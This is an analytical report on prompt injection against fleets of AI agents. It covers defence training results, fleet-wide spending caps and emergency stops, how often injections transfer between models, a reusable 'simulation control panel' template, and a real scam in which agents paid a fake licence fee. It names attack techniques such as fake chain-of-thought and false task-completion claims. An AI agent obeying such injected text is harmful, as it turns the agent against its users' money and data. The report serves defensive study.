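The most successful method hijacked the version trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of 40 test tasks, but the version trained on RL-Hammer's collection in only 27.5%. The table gives the highest hijacking rate for two models and two kinds of training. Imitation means the model learned to copy recorded correct actions. The last column is for a third attacker, which is part of the researchers' own system, PIPETTE.

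| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, yet its collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows. However, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the two differ by only one or two tasks in every row except the top one. Even the top row's gap, 19 tasks against 11, would arise by chance roughly 6% of the time if the two versions were equally vulnerable. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains that the researchers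 chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

The study is therefore good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that a larger collection makes the defence worse. PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 injections on Qwen3-4B, and gave the best defence in every row.

He and colleagues attribute much of the difference to variety. An attacker rewarded for every success can keep repeating one technique, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. PISmith and RL-Hammer both include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text, and RL-Hammer's developers found that the attacker could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

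PIPETTE rewards new techniques instead. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, and software condenses thousands of these descriptions into a short dictionary of techniques. Another language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how fully the dictionary explains each new injection. The attacker's additional reward is

additional reward = success × (1 − score)

Success is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it doesn't. An injection gets almost no extra reward if it works but uses only familiar techniques, or if it is original but fails. The dictionary keeps its old entries as it grows, so the attacker cannot get the reward again by returning to an earlier technique.

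He and colleagues also used this score to check their explanation, by measuring how well each growing collection accounted for a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. These results fit the explanation, but nobody has checked the scores against human judgment, and the researchers don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

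Retraining can also make an agent less useful, because it may learn to give up whenever something looks suspicious. Llama-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training, but only 15.5% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. Some of the low rates in the table may therefore come from agents that do less. PIPETTE's full training method teaches the agent to check, before it acts, whether the content it just read is meant to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. With this method, Llama-8B completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks.

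Attackers who revised their texts hijacked fully trained PIPETTE agents in at most 10% of the 40 tasks. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. But the attacking model was small, and Google DeepMind's tests suggest that a better attacker would succeed more often.

Even a good repair mainly reduces the number of injections that work, and the rest may hijack as many agents as before. Suppose again that 4% of injections each hijack half of 1,000 copies. A repair that stops three quarters of those injections lowers the average from 20 hijacked agents per attack to five, but each injection that still works hijacks about 500.

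### Limits that hold when an agent is deceived

In March 2026 OpenAI compared an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. The employer expects some customers to lie to or threaten the worker, so it doesn't depend on the worker's judgment alone. Ordinary software limits how much each customer can receive and flags emails that look like phishing. OpenAI advises companies to ask what controls they would place on a person in the agent's position, and to place the same ones on the agent. OpenAI doesn't think filters can replace these controls, because recognising a well-made injection is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

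The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, gives similar advice in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. It recommends limits enforced outside the model's reasoning, so that no text the model reads can override them. It also warns against combining access to private data, exposure to strangers' content and the ability to send information out. An email agent that can write only to approved recipients may still be misled by an attacker's email, but it can't forward the inbox to the attacker. Such restrictions make an agent less useful. Asking the user to confirm each action preserves more of its abilities, but users may approve the requests without reading them.

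A limit also has to be strict enough to matter. GPT-Red practiced its attacks on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It made the agent reduce an expensive item to $0.50, order another worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel a customer's order. The system's minimum price of $0.50 prevented almost none of the loss. Requiring a person to approve any price below cost would have given someone a chance to stop both sales.

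OpenAI's comparison, which describes limiting "the impact of compromising an individual agent", is less helpful for a fleet. In a call centre, a lie that fools one worker will usually fail with many of the others, so a limit on each worker also tends to limit the total damage. This is much less certain with copies of one model, because a lie that fools one copy may fool the others too.

### Limits on the whole fleet

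Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that can each pay up to $500 a day in refunds. The company can lose at most $10,000 in a day if an attacker hijacks 20 of them, but $500,000 if the attacker hijacks them all. The cap on each agent does not fix the total loss, because the company may add more agents and the cap resets every day.

Now suppose genuine refunds usually total $15,000 a day and the company also caps the fleet's refunds at $30,000. The table shows the most an attacker could steal in one day.

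| Caps | 20 agents hijacked | All 1,000 hijacked | All hijacked after the fleet doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 per agent | $10,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500 per agent and $30,000 for the fleet | $10,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The fleet cap works only if one central system approves each payment before the money leaves. If the agents checked the running total themselves, hundreds could see room under the cap at the same moment and all pay. An attacker could also use up the cap deliberately, leaving genuine customers waiting for their refunds. Companies can set similar caps on other harms, such as the number of files the whole fleet may delete in an hour.

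Giving each agent its own credentials, such as passwords or keys, mainly limits the damage that one hijacked agent can do. If all 1,000 agents share a key to every customer's file, one hijacked agent can expose every customer. If each agent can open only its own customer's file, one hijacked agent exposes one customer, but 1,000 hijacked agents still expose 1,000. Credentials also limit the damage from hijacking the whole fleet when they deny every agent a permission. If no agent can delete the company's backups, an attacker who hijacks all 1,000 can't use them to delete the backups.

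Staged updates limit the damage from a new version. If a company gives the version to 50 agents first and watches them for a week, any weakness it introduces affects at most 50 agents during that time. Staging doesn't protect against a weakness the old version already has, and it delays any repair in the new version for the other 950 agents. A company could release general upgrades in stages but send urgent repairs to every agent at once. Google's quick changes to central settings suit urgent repairs, although a rule that blocks one pattern of text may only be a stopgap until the retrained model is ready.

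An emergency stop cuts off every agent's tools at once, but it can't recover data that has already left the company, so it has to act quickly. If each of 1,000 hijacked agents refunds $50 every six minutes, the company loses $50,000 each time. If a manager stops them after two rounds, the company has already lost $100,000, more than three times what the fleet cap would have allowed. An automatic stop can react sooner if it monitors the fleet's total refunds. A single $50 refund looks normal, but $50,000 in six minutes is plainly wrong at a company that usually refunds $15,000 a day.

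Underhill (2025), in *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, recommends isolating agents from core systems and limiting how much or how fast they act. A company running many copies of an agent needs to apply those limits to their combined activity as well as to each copy.

### Sharing incident reports between companies

A company's caps limit only its own losses. If one injection worked at 1,000 companies, each with a daily cap of $30,000, together they could still lose $30 million in a day. The provider could repair the model for all of them, but only after learning about the attack.

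In a commentary for SC Media, the founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company argue that businesses should share reports of such incidents, because many run agents on similar models and would otherwise each have to discover the same weakness alone. The company has a commercial interest in better claims data, but the argument is sound regardless.

Copies of an agent fail together more often than employees do, so a report of an attack on one agent is stronger evidence that others are vulnerable than a similar report about an employee would be. A company that learns of an attack on a similar agent elsewhere therefore has good reason to test its own agents immediately.

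To make that possible, the founders of the underwriting company want reports to record what the agent read, which tools it used, what it did and which safeguards failed. Reports should include copies of outside material, because a web page that held an injection may later change or disappear. The founders also want a common format, so that companies can recognise repeated attacks. They want reporting to be anonymous, because companies fear legal liability and exposing sensitive information. Their proposal is modelled on NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation incidents and on CyberAcuView, through which insurers share data on cyber risk.

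Some information about weaknesses is already shared. Google reproduces publicly disclosed attacks to check its own products. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from Britain's AI Security Institute, some of which led it to change its products or retrain its filters. Public registers also exist, but their entries may be too brief to use in a test. For example, the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) offers an AI-generated summary of the flaw.

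A report detailed enough for defenders to use would also give attackers a ready-made injection for every copy that still had the weakness. Companies could reduce this risk by sending the full report only to the provider and other businesses running the same model, then publishing a general description after the repair. Radware waited for repairs before disclosing ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent. Customers who stay on an old version would still be exposed, so they would need a warning before publication.

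## How often one attack works on different models

A report of a new injection is useful to other companies running the same model. Companies running different models may need it too, depending on the transfer rate, which is the share of injections successful against one model that also work on another. The largest public measurement comes from Gray Swan's competition, where the rate depended heavily on which model the attacker beat first.

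Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models: the 13 in the competition, Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. Each attack kept its original scenario, so only the model changed. The table groups some of the attacks by the model they first worked on.

| Model the attacks first beat | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
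| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

An attack that had worked on Opus 4.5 was about as likely to work on a different model as to work on Opus again, so replacing Opus with one of the other models would have given a company little or no extra protection against these attacks. But replacing Qwen3 VL with Opus would have stopped practically every attack that had worked on Qwen. None of the 276 attempts to use those attacks on Opus succeeded, so their true success rate is probably below about 1%.

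About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the whole collection, worked on Opus 4.5. At least 22 of them were among the 44 that had already worked on it, so attacks from the other 12 models worked at most about 1.7% of the time.

### Why transfer runs mostly in one direction

Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks that can overcome strong safety training exploit fundamental weaknesses in how many models follow instructions. Attacks on weaker models often rely on simpler tricks that stronger models resist. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, describes the same one-way pattern. CAISI helped to analyse the data, so this isn't independent confirmation.

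Differences in the models' failure rates account for much of the asymmetry, though the explanation may also be right. Suppose attackers try the same 10,000 texts on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the competition's success rates of 0.5% and 8.5%, 50 texts would work on Opus and 850 on Gemini. If 30 texts work on both, then 60% of the attacks that work on Opus also work on Gemini, but only 3.5% of the attacks that work on Gemini also work on Opus. Even if all 50 worked on Gemini, the second figure would rise only to 5.9%. Any two models with such different failure rates will show this pattern if their failures overlap much at all.

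If Opus and Gemini failed independently, only about four of the 50 texts that worked on Opus would also work on Gemini. At transfer rates of 44% to 81%, between 22 and 40 would. So the failures are strongly linked. A deep flaw in all models could explain this, but some participants may also have written better attacks, and a well-written attack may work on most models for different reasons.

For two models with different failure rates p and q, the failure correlation is

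ρ = (P(both fail) − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

For Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies, this gives a correlation between 0.09 and 0.18. That is closer to the correlation for two employees at UC San Diego Health (0.08) than for two copies of Opus (at least about 0.5). It is low mainly because Opus resists most of the attacks that beat Gemini. With failure rates this different, the correlation could not exceed 0.23 even if every attack that beat Opus also beat Gemini.

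This estimate assumes that participants tried similar attacks on both models. The assumption is plausible because the competition hid the models' names and offered each participant a random one first. But participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. Someone who beat Opus may have used a text that had already beaten several weaker models, so its later success on those models would be expected. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the transfer rates.

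The rates also come from single runs, so those for the 44 Opus attacks are rough. Ten of the 13 competition models ran without reasoning. About 30% of the attacks worked on Kimi K2 when it reasoned first, and 35% worked when it didn't. The real difference may be larger, because the collection included 211 attacks that had already worked on the reasoning version. But reasoning may not lower transfer between other models, since it made Claude Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in Anthropic's browser tests.

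In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports less detailed but consistent results from an earlier Gray Swan challenge, in which between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

Gray Swan hoped to repeat the later competition every quarter, but its research news up to August 2026 includes no results from another round. Anthropic's July 2026 tests on a newer Gray Swan benchmark do show that models still differ widely. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on Muse Spark, the most resistant non-Anthropic model, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time, more than eight times the rate for Claude Opus 5.

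A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. These results don't include transfer rates, but if both models faced the same attacks, at most about 6% of the attacks that succeeded against Sol could also have succeeded against Opus 5.

### One template in 21 scenarios

An attacker can reuse a text on other targets if it needs only small edits to work there. Dziemian and colleagues used software to measure how similar the successful texts were, and found five families of near-identical texts that each worked in at least three scenarios. The largest family contained 63 texts, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 presented the agent's situation as a simulation and the attacker's instructions as commands from the simulation's control panel.

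A single participant wrote all 63, so one person's idea, with minor changes, worked against models from several companies on very different tasks. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered templates of this kind.

Dziemian and colleagues call these families "universal", which is still too strong. Nine models and 21 scenarios make 189 combinations, and 63 successful texts can cover at most a third of them. The count also leaves out every failed attempt with the template. Across the competition, attempts that presented the task as a simulation, game or story succeeded 3.7% of the time, only slightly more often than the 3.2% for all attempts. The other four families were smaller, covering three to eight scenarios each.

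Some techniques work better on particular models. Fake Chain-of-Thought was the most successful technique in the competition, but in the reruns on other models it worked 27% of the time, while the best techniques worked around 30% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the format for reasoning may differ between models. If so, an attacker could raise the success rate somewhat by preparing a version for each format.

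### A real scam tested on 26 models

Gray Swan's attacks had all worked on at least one model before anyone measured how often they worked on others. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes attacks the company found on real websites. One site was made to look like documentation for a software package and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence. Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments with no spending limit, then tested it on the site with each of 26 models, without putting real money at risk.

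Four of the 26 models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 26 companies had each used a different model, four would have lost money to the scam. If they had all used the same model, probably all or none would have paid. Two of the four models are from Meta and two are from Google, which suggests that models from the same developer share weaknesses, but four cases are too few to establish this.

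A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency. It misled GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under different conditions, but no model fell for both scams. When Zscaler also gave the models the official DeBank site, none of the 26 accepted the fake one.

Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so some of the 22 that didn't pay might pay on another run. The scams were also cruder than the competition's best attacks, and nothing suggests that the scammers had tested them on these models. The result is a reasonable guide to how a mass-produced scam might spread, but not to how a well-prepared attack would.

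OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary from early July, claims that the two campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't establish this. The scammers' cryptocurrency account had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks.

### How many attacks it takes to break a group

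Transfer rates compare models two at a time. An attacker facing a group of models may instead want to know how few different attacks would break most of them, which can't be fully worked out from pairwise rates. Similarly, *CO · FAILURE* points out that the correlation between each pair of models' wrong answers doesn't determine how often all the models are wrong at once.

Two imaginary groups of four models show the problem. Each group faces five attacks, and the table lists the models that each attack breaks.

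| Attack | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B |
| 2 | A | A, C |
| 3 | B | B, C |
| 4 | C | none |
| 5 | D | D |

In both groups, A, B and C are each vulnerable to two attacks, and exactly one attack works on both models in any pair of them. The transfer rate between any two of these models is therefore 50%. D shares no weakness with the others in either group. Yet an attacker can break every model in Group 1 with two attacks, 1 and 5, and needs three to break every model in Group 2.

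Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure that captures this difference. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models in the group:

SAR = k / M

The SAR for breaking all the models is 2/4 = 0.5 in Group 1 and 3/4 = 0.75 in Group 2. The SAR for breaking three quarters of them is 0.25 in Group 1 and 0.5 in Group 2. Four identical models would have a SAR of 0.25 whatever share had to be broken, because one attack would break them all.

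A low SAR indicates a monoculture, but a high one is ambiguous. SAR is 1 if every model needs its own attack, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also set it to 1 if no set of attacks can break enough of the models. Four models with four different weaknesses can therefore score the same as four models with none. The lowest possible score depends on the number of models, since a single attack that breaks every model gives a SAR of 1/4 for four models and 1/8 for eight.

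Nobody can list every possible attack on a language model, so the researchers estimate SAR with a greedy search. The search looks for one text that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats this with the rest until it has broken enough of the group. If it can't find a text that breaks two or more of the remaining models, it attacks one of them separately.

A search that starts with the attack that breaks the most models can use more attacks than necessary. Suppose one attack breaks models A and B, another breaks B and C, and a third breaks C and D. The first and third are enough to break all four models. But each attack breaks two models, so the search may start with the second, and then it needs both of the others to break A and D.

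The possible excess has a limit. If the search finds k̂ attacks and the true minimum is k*, then

k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) k*

Here τ is the number of models to break, and α measures the quality of the search. α is 1 if each new text breaks as many of the remaining models as any text could, and 0.5 if each is guaranteed to break only at least half that many. For eight models, the estimate can be up to about three times the true minimum with a perfect search, and about five times with α at 0.5. In practice nobody knows α, because nobody knows the best possible text. A drop in the estimate could therefore mean that the models' weaknesses overlap more, or only that the search has improved.

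### Weaknesses that models may inherit

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used SAR to study distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. DeepSeek, for example, trained versions of Qwen and Llama on the outputs of its own DeepSeek-R1. Other people have taken models from five developers, trained them on outputs attributed to Claude, and published the resulting versions. A company that buys models from different suppliers could therefore end up with several that learned from the same teacher.

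The researchers first tested the idea on 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. They trained all the programs on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher. Afterwards, it took fewer distinct attacks to break 85% of the group, although no individual program had become noticeably easier to attack.

They then tested two groups of language models on 100 harmful requests. One group had eight models from five developers, and the other had five Qwen models and one Llama model. The researchers trained both groups on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and then on outputs from Claude Opus. The search added a short text to each request, and a model counted as broken if it gave a harmful answer. The table gives the average number of attacks the search needed for each request.

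| Training | All eight models | Half of the eight | All six models | Half of the six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 5.408 | 2.0 | 3.258 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 4.072 | 1.5 | 3.072 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, then Claude outputs | 3.824 | 1.4 | 1.728 | 1.0 |

The number of attacks fell at every stage for each group as a whole. Most of the drop came after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs for the eight models and after training on Claude's for the six, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

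It is less clear that the models inherited shared weaknesses. If the search could not break the whole group, the researchers counted one attack per model, so one model that was hard to break could raise the count for a request from perhaps three to eight. Training that made this model easier to break would lower the average sharply without making any two models more alike. The figures for breaking half of each group depend much less on one resistant model. They still fell by about a quarter for the group of eight after the first round of training, but didn't change for the group of six.

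A group of ten smaller models offers better evidence. After the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the group's SAR for breaking 85% of them fell by 15.0%, while their average individual resistance fell by only 5.3%. The group's SAR also fell earlier in training. Together with the digit programs, this suggests that models' weaknesses can become more alike without each model becoming much weaker.

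The experiments lack a comparison group in which each model learned from a different teacher, so it is hard to separate the effect of sharing a teacher from the effect of any further training. The appendix also lists the original versions of the six models as "base" models, which their developers had not trained to refuse harmful requests. The first step for these six therefore compares two rather different kinds of model.

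Even a firm result would apply only indirectly to hijacked agents. In these tests the attacker was the user, who wanted a forbidden answer, whereas an indirect injection works against the user. The search also relied on far more access to the models than an outsider has to Claude or GPT. A model trained on a teacher model's answers might also learn how to treat instructions in emails, but these experiments didn't test that.

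### Models that make the same ordinary mistakes

There is much more research on ordinary errors, such as wrong answers to exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models and more possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%.

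Models from the same company agreed two to seven percentage points more often. Accurate models also made more similar mistakes than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, companies that all choose the best available models will get models that make increasingly similar mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement in a test of 15 models. When several models were wrong on the same question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But all 15 failed together on only 1.6% of the questions.

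*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. The website Future Shock published the study in August without peer review. It used records of 395 models on 27,842 questions. On one measure of how much more the models agreed in their failures than chance would predict, the median was 0.498. After Zinner allowed for the difficulty of each question, the median correlation between models was −0.018, or practically zero. These are different measures, so the difference between the two numbers has no exact meaning, but most of the agreement disappeared. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare. In a separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive link between models from different families remained.

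Both results can be true, because difficult questions make models fail together even if the models share no particular flaw. Eckhardt and Lee made the same point about separately written programs. Suppose that two models each miss 10% of the questions in the easy half of an exam and 50% in the hard half, and fail independently on any one question. Both then fail on 13% of all questions, instead of the 9% that independence would predict over the whole exam. This gives a correlation of about 0.19 over the whole exam, but the correlation is zero once a researcher allows for difficulty.

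Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on the data that Kim and colleagues had used. They predicted each model's chance of a correct answer from three numbers:

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, and a measures how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues then looked for any correlation that these predictions did not explain. They treated every possible answer as a separate item, so the method could also account for unusually tempting wrong answers. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

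However, nobody measures difficulty independently of the models. A question counts as hard when many models get it wrong, but they might get it wrong because they share a flaw. When Jo and colleagues applied the method only to OpenAI's models, they found almost no correlation among them. As they added models from other companies, which failed on different questions, a correlation between OpenAI's models appeared. A near-zero result like Zinner's could therefore mean that models are largely independent, or that nearly all the models in the sample are alike. Jo and colleagues could not tell which was true of the 71-model set. They also proved that a flexible enough allowance for difficulty can make any pattern of failures look independent.

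For a company that runs several models, the correlation before this adjustment is often more relevant. If one injection hijacks agents on two models, the loss is the same whether the injection is hard for every model to resist or exploits a flaw that only those two share. The cause matters when the company chooses a replacement, because a third model would help only if the flaw is limited to the first two.

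Attackers also choose inputs to make models fail, unlike people who write exams. In the example above, an attacker who used only the hard questions would make both models fail on the same question 25% of the time, instead of 13%. Adjusting for difficulty removes the differences between questions that an attacker looks for.

Even the unadjusted figures are weak evidence about attacks, because a model that knows more is not necessarily harder to hijack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning version of Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, but attackers in Gray Swan's competition succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between test scores and resistance to attack, and it could easily be due to chance. They think each developer's training methods matter more. Two models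 could therefore make the same mistakes on science questions but be vulnerable to quite different injections.

One part of Zinner's study is closer to prompt injection. Models failed together 4.3 times as often when their instructions strongly conflicted. Zinner treats this as a separate way for models to fail together and doesn't claim it is common in practice. If the figure compares raw rates of joint failure, it may not show any increase in correlation, because two independent models that each fail about 2.1 times as often will fail together about 4.3 times as often.

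## What a fleet gains and loses by using several models

If two models share only some of their weaknesses, a company can use the difference in two ways. It can divide its tasks between them, so that an injection that works on only one model hijacks only part of the fleet. Or it can require one model's approval before the other acts, so that an injection has to work on both. Both approaches have precedents. Security specialists have argued since 2003 about whether the world's computers should run more than one operating system, and in the 1980s software engineers measured how often separately written programs make the same mistakes.

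### The dispute over Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that the world had come to depend on one operating system, Microsoft Windows, which had 94% of the American consumer market. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Spare computers protect against random faults, but not against an attack that can also reach the spares. Geer and his co-authors therefore wanted more than one operating system in use.

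CRN's *Security Guru*, an Associated Press story from 2004, collected some of the replies. The security consultant Marcus Ranum pointed out that planting three strains of corn protects a farmer against some diseases, but without a fence, deer will eat all three. Similarly, if an AI agent can make payments of any size, adding a second model won't limit them. Scott Charney of Microsoft said that adding a second operating system would hardly deter skilled attackers, and that real diversity would take thousands of systems, which would be almost impossible to connect. This objection is weaker for AI agents, because all language models read and write ordinary text. A company can replace one model with another fairly easily, although it has to test its instructions and safeguards again.

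The other complaint was cost. In a post to a firewall mailing list, Ranum (2005) called the idea of a software monoculture "ridiculous" and said administration costs go "off the chart" as systems become more varied.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still thought monocultures dangerous but found three flaws in the argument he had signed in 2003. First, computers that run the same software still differ in ways the argument ignored. The Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because the others had different firewalls, settings, updates or antivirus programs. Second, the argument understated the drawbacks of diversity, since one system that experts have locked down can be much safer than two that less expert staff look after. Third, a company can manage only two or three systems, far fewer than the hundreds of varieties that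 protect South America's potato crop, and an attacker can choose the weakest.

Storm's success rate of 1% or less probably understates the risk to a fleet of agents. One company's agents often have the same instructions, tools and filters, and in Gray Swan's reruns, an attack that had already beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked again in the same setup at least half the time. Schneier's claim that two systems are "little better than one" is too pessimistic about the largest loss, because using two equally strong models with no common weakness would halve it. But he is right about an attacker who needs only one way in.

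An analyst at Securosis sided with Ranum for different reasons: companies had become good at restoring hacked computers from backups, and the same kinds of flaw appear in everyone's software. Backups help less when a hijacked agent has already paid a thief or leaked a secret.

The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider examined which attacks diversity stops. In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to run almost identical software on all its desktop computers, and they held a workshop on the risks. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) divides attacks into three kinds. The last column of the table adds a rough equivalent of each for AI agents.

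| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of using different systems | Equivalent for AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration | A mistake in the settings | Harmful, because there are more settings to get right | An agent with permissions it doesn't need |
| Technology | A flaw in the software | Helpful, because the flaw is in fewer machines | An injection that works on one model |
| Trust | One machine's trust in another | Harmful, because any weak machine gives a way in | A hijacked agent that gives orders to others |

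The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform desktops and to vary each copy of the software automatically, with random changes that don't affect what the program does. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) recommends the same combination. This advice depends on configuration attacks being the most common kind, which the workshop participants believed but had no data to confirm. If technology attacks had been more common, the case for uniform desktops would have been weaker.

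### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers who run several versions of a program and compare the outputs rely on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

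The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made the same errors. For example, four of the 27 assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds the numbers.

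The experiment's figures also support using several versions, although people often cite it as evidence against the practice. They imply that when one program failed, another program chosen at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, roughly 36 times the rate independence would give. In the other 98% or so of cases, the second program would have been right, so comparing the two would have exposed the error. No input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a majority vote among all of them would never have been wrong. Knight and Leveson concluded that several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. They thought that more versions might make up the difference, but suggested that engineers wait for further evidence before using the method where a failure could endanger lives.

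Supporters of the method objected to these conclusions. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing their work inaccurately.

The 98% figure doesn't apply to prompt injection, because the test inputs were random. An enemy who could choose the radar data would have used the inputs that defeated eight programs. Attackers choose the text an agent reads, so the protection a second model gives depends on whether any text defeats both models and how hard that text is to find.

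The high cost of writing each version also held the method back. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again now that language models write code cheaply. For AI agents, the versions already exist because several developers sell competing models, but a company still pays for every extra run.

### Dividing tasks between models

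In a divided fleet, each task goes to one of several models, and no other model reviews the work. As the earlier examples showed, dividing a fleet between equally strong models leaves the average loss unchanged and makes the largest losses rarer. But real models are rarely equally strong. Attacks in Gray Swan's competition succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table applies those rates to 1,000 agents, assuming for simplicity that all copies of a model fail together. In the third row, 60% of the attacks that beat Opus also beat Gemini, which is within the range Gray Swan measured for other models.

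| Fleet | Average number hijacked per attack | Chance of losing any agents | Chance of losing all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Opus | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Half each, independent failures | 45 | 9.0% | 0.04% |
| Half each, 60% transfer | 45 | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| All Gemini | 85 | 8.5% | 8.5% |

A company that moved half its agents from Opus to Gemini would multiply its average loss by nine. If the models failed independently, the move would make a total loss 12 times less likely. With 60% transfer, the chance of a total loss would fall only from one in 200 to about one in 330, and very few companies would find that worth a ninefold increase in average loss. A company that moved half its agents from Gemini to Opus would lower both its average loss and its chance of a total loss, but it would gain more by moving them all.

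Dividing the fleet between two models makes more sense if the second is about as strong as the first. If each model fails on 2% of attacks, the chance that an attack defeats the whole fleet falls from 2% to 0.04% if their failures are independent, or to 1.2% if 60% of the attacks that defeat one model also defeat the other.

These figures describe attackers who send untested messages. An attacker who tests privately can start with the weaker model. At the competition's average rates, finding a message that works takes about 12 attempts against Gemini and 200 against Opus. Against the divided fleet, the attacker can capture 500 agents after about 12 attempts and needs roughly 200 more to capture the rest. Adding Gemini makes half the fleet much easier to capture and raises the number of attempts needed to capture all of it by only about 6%.

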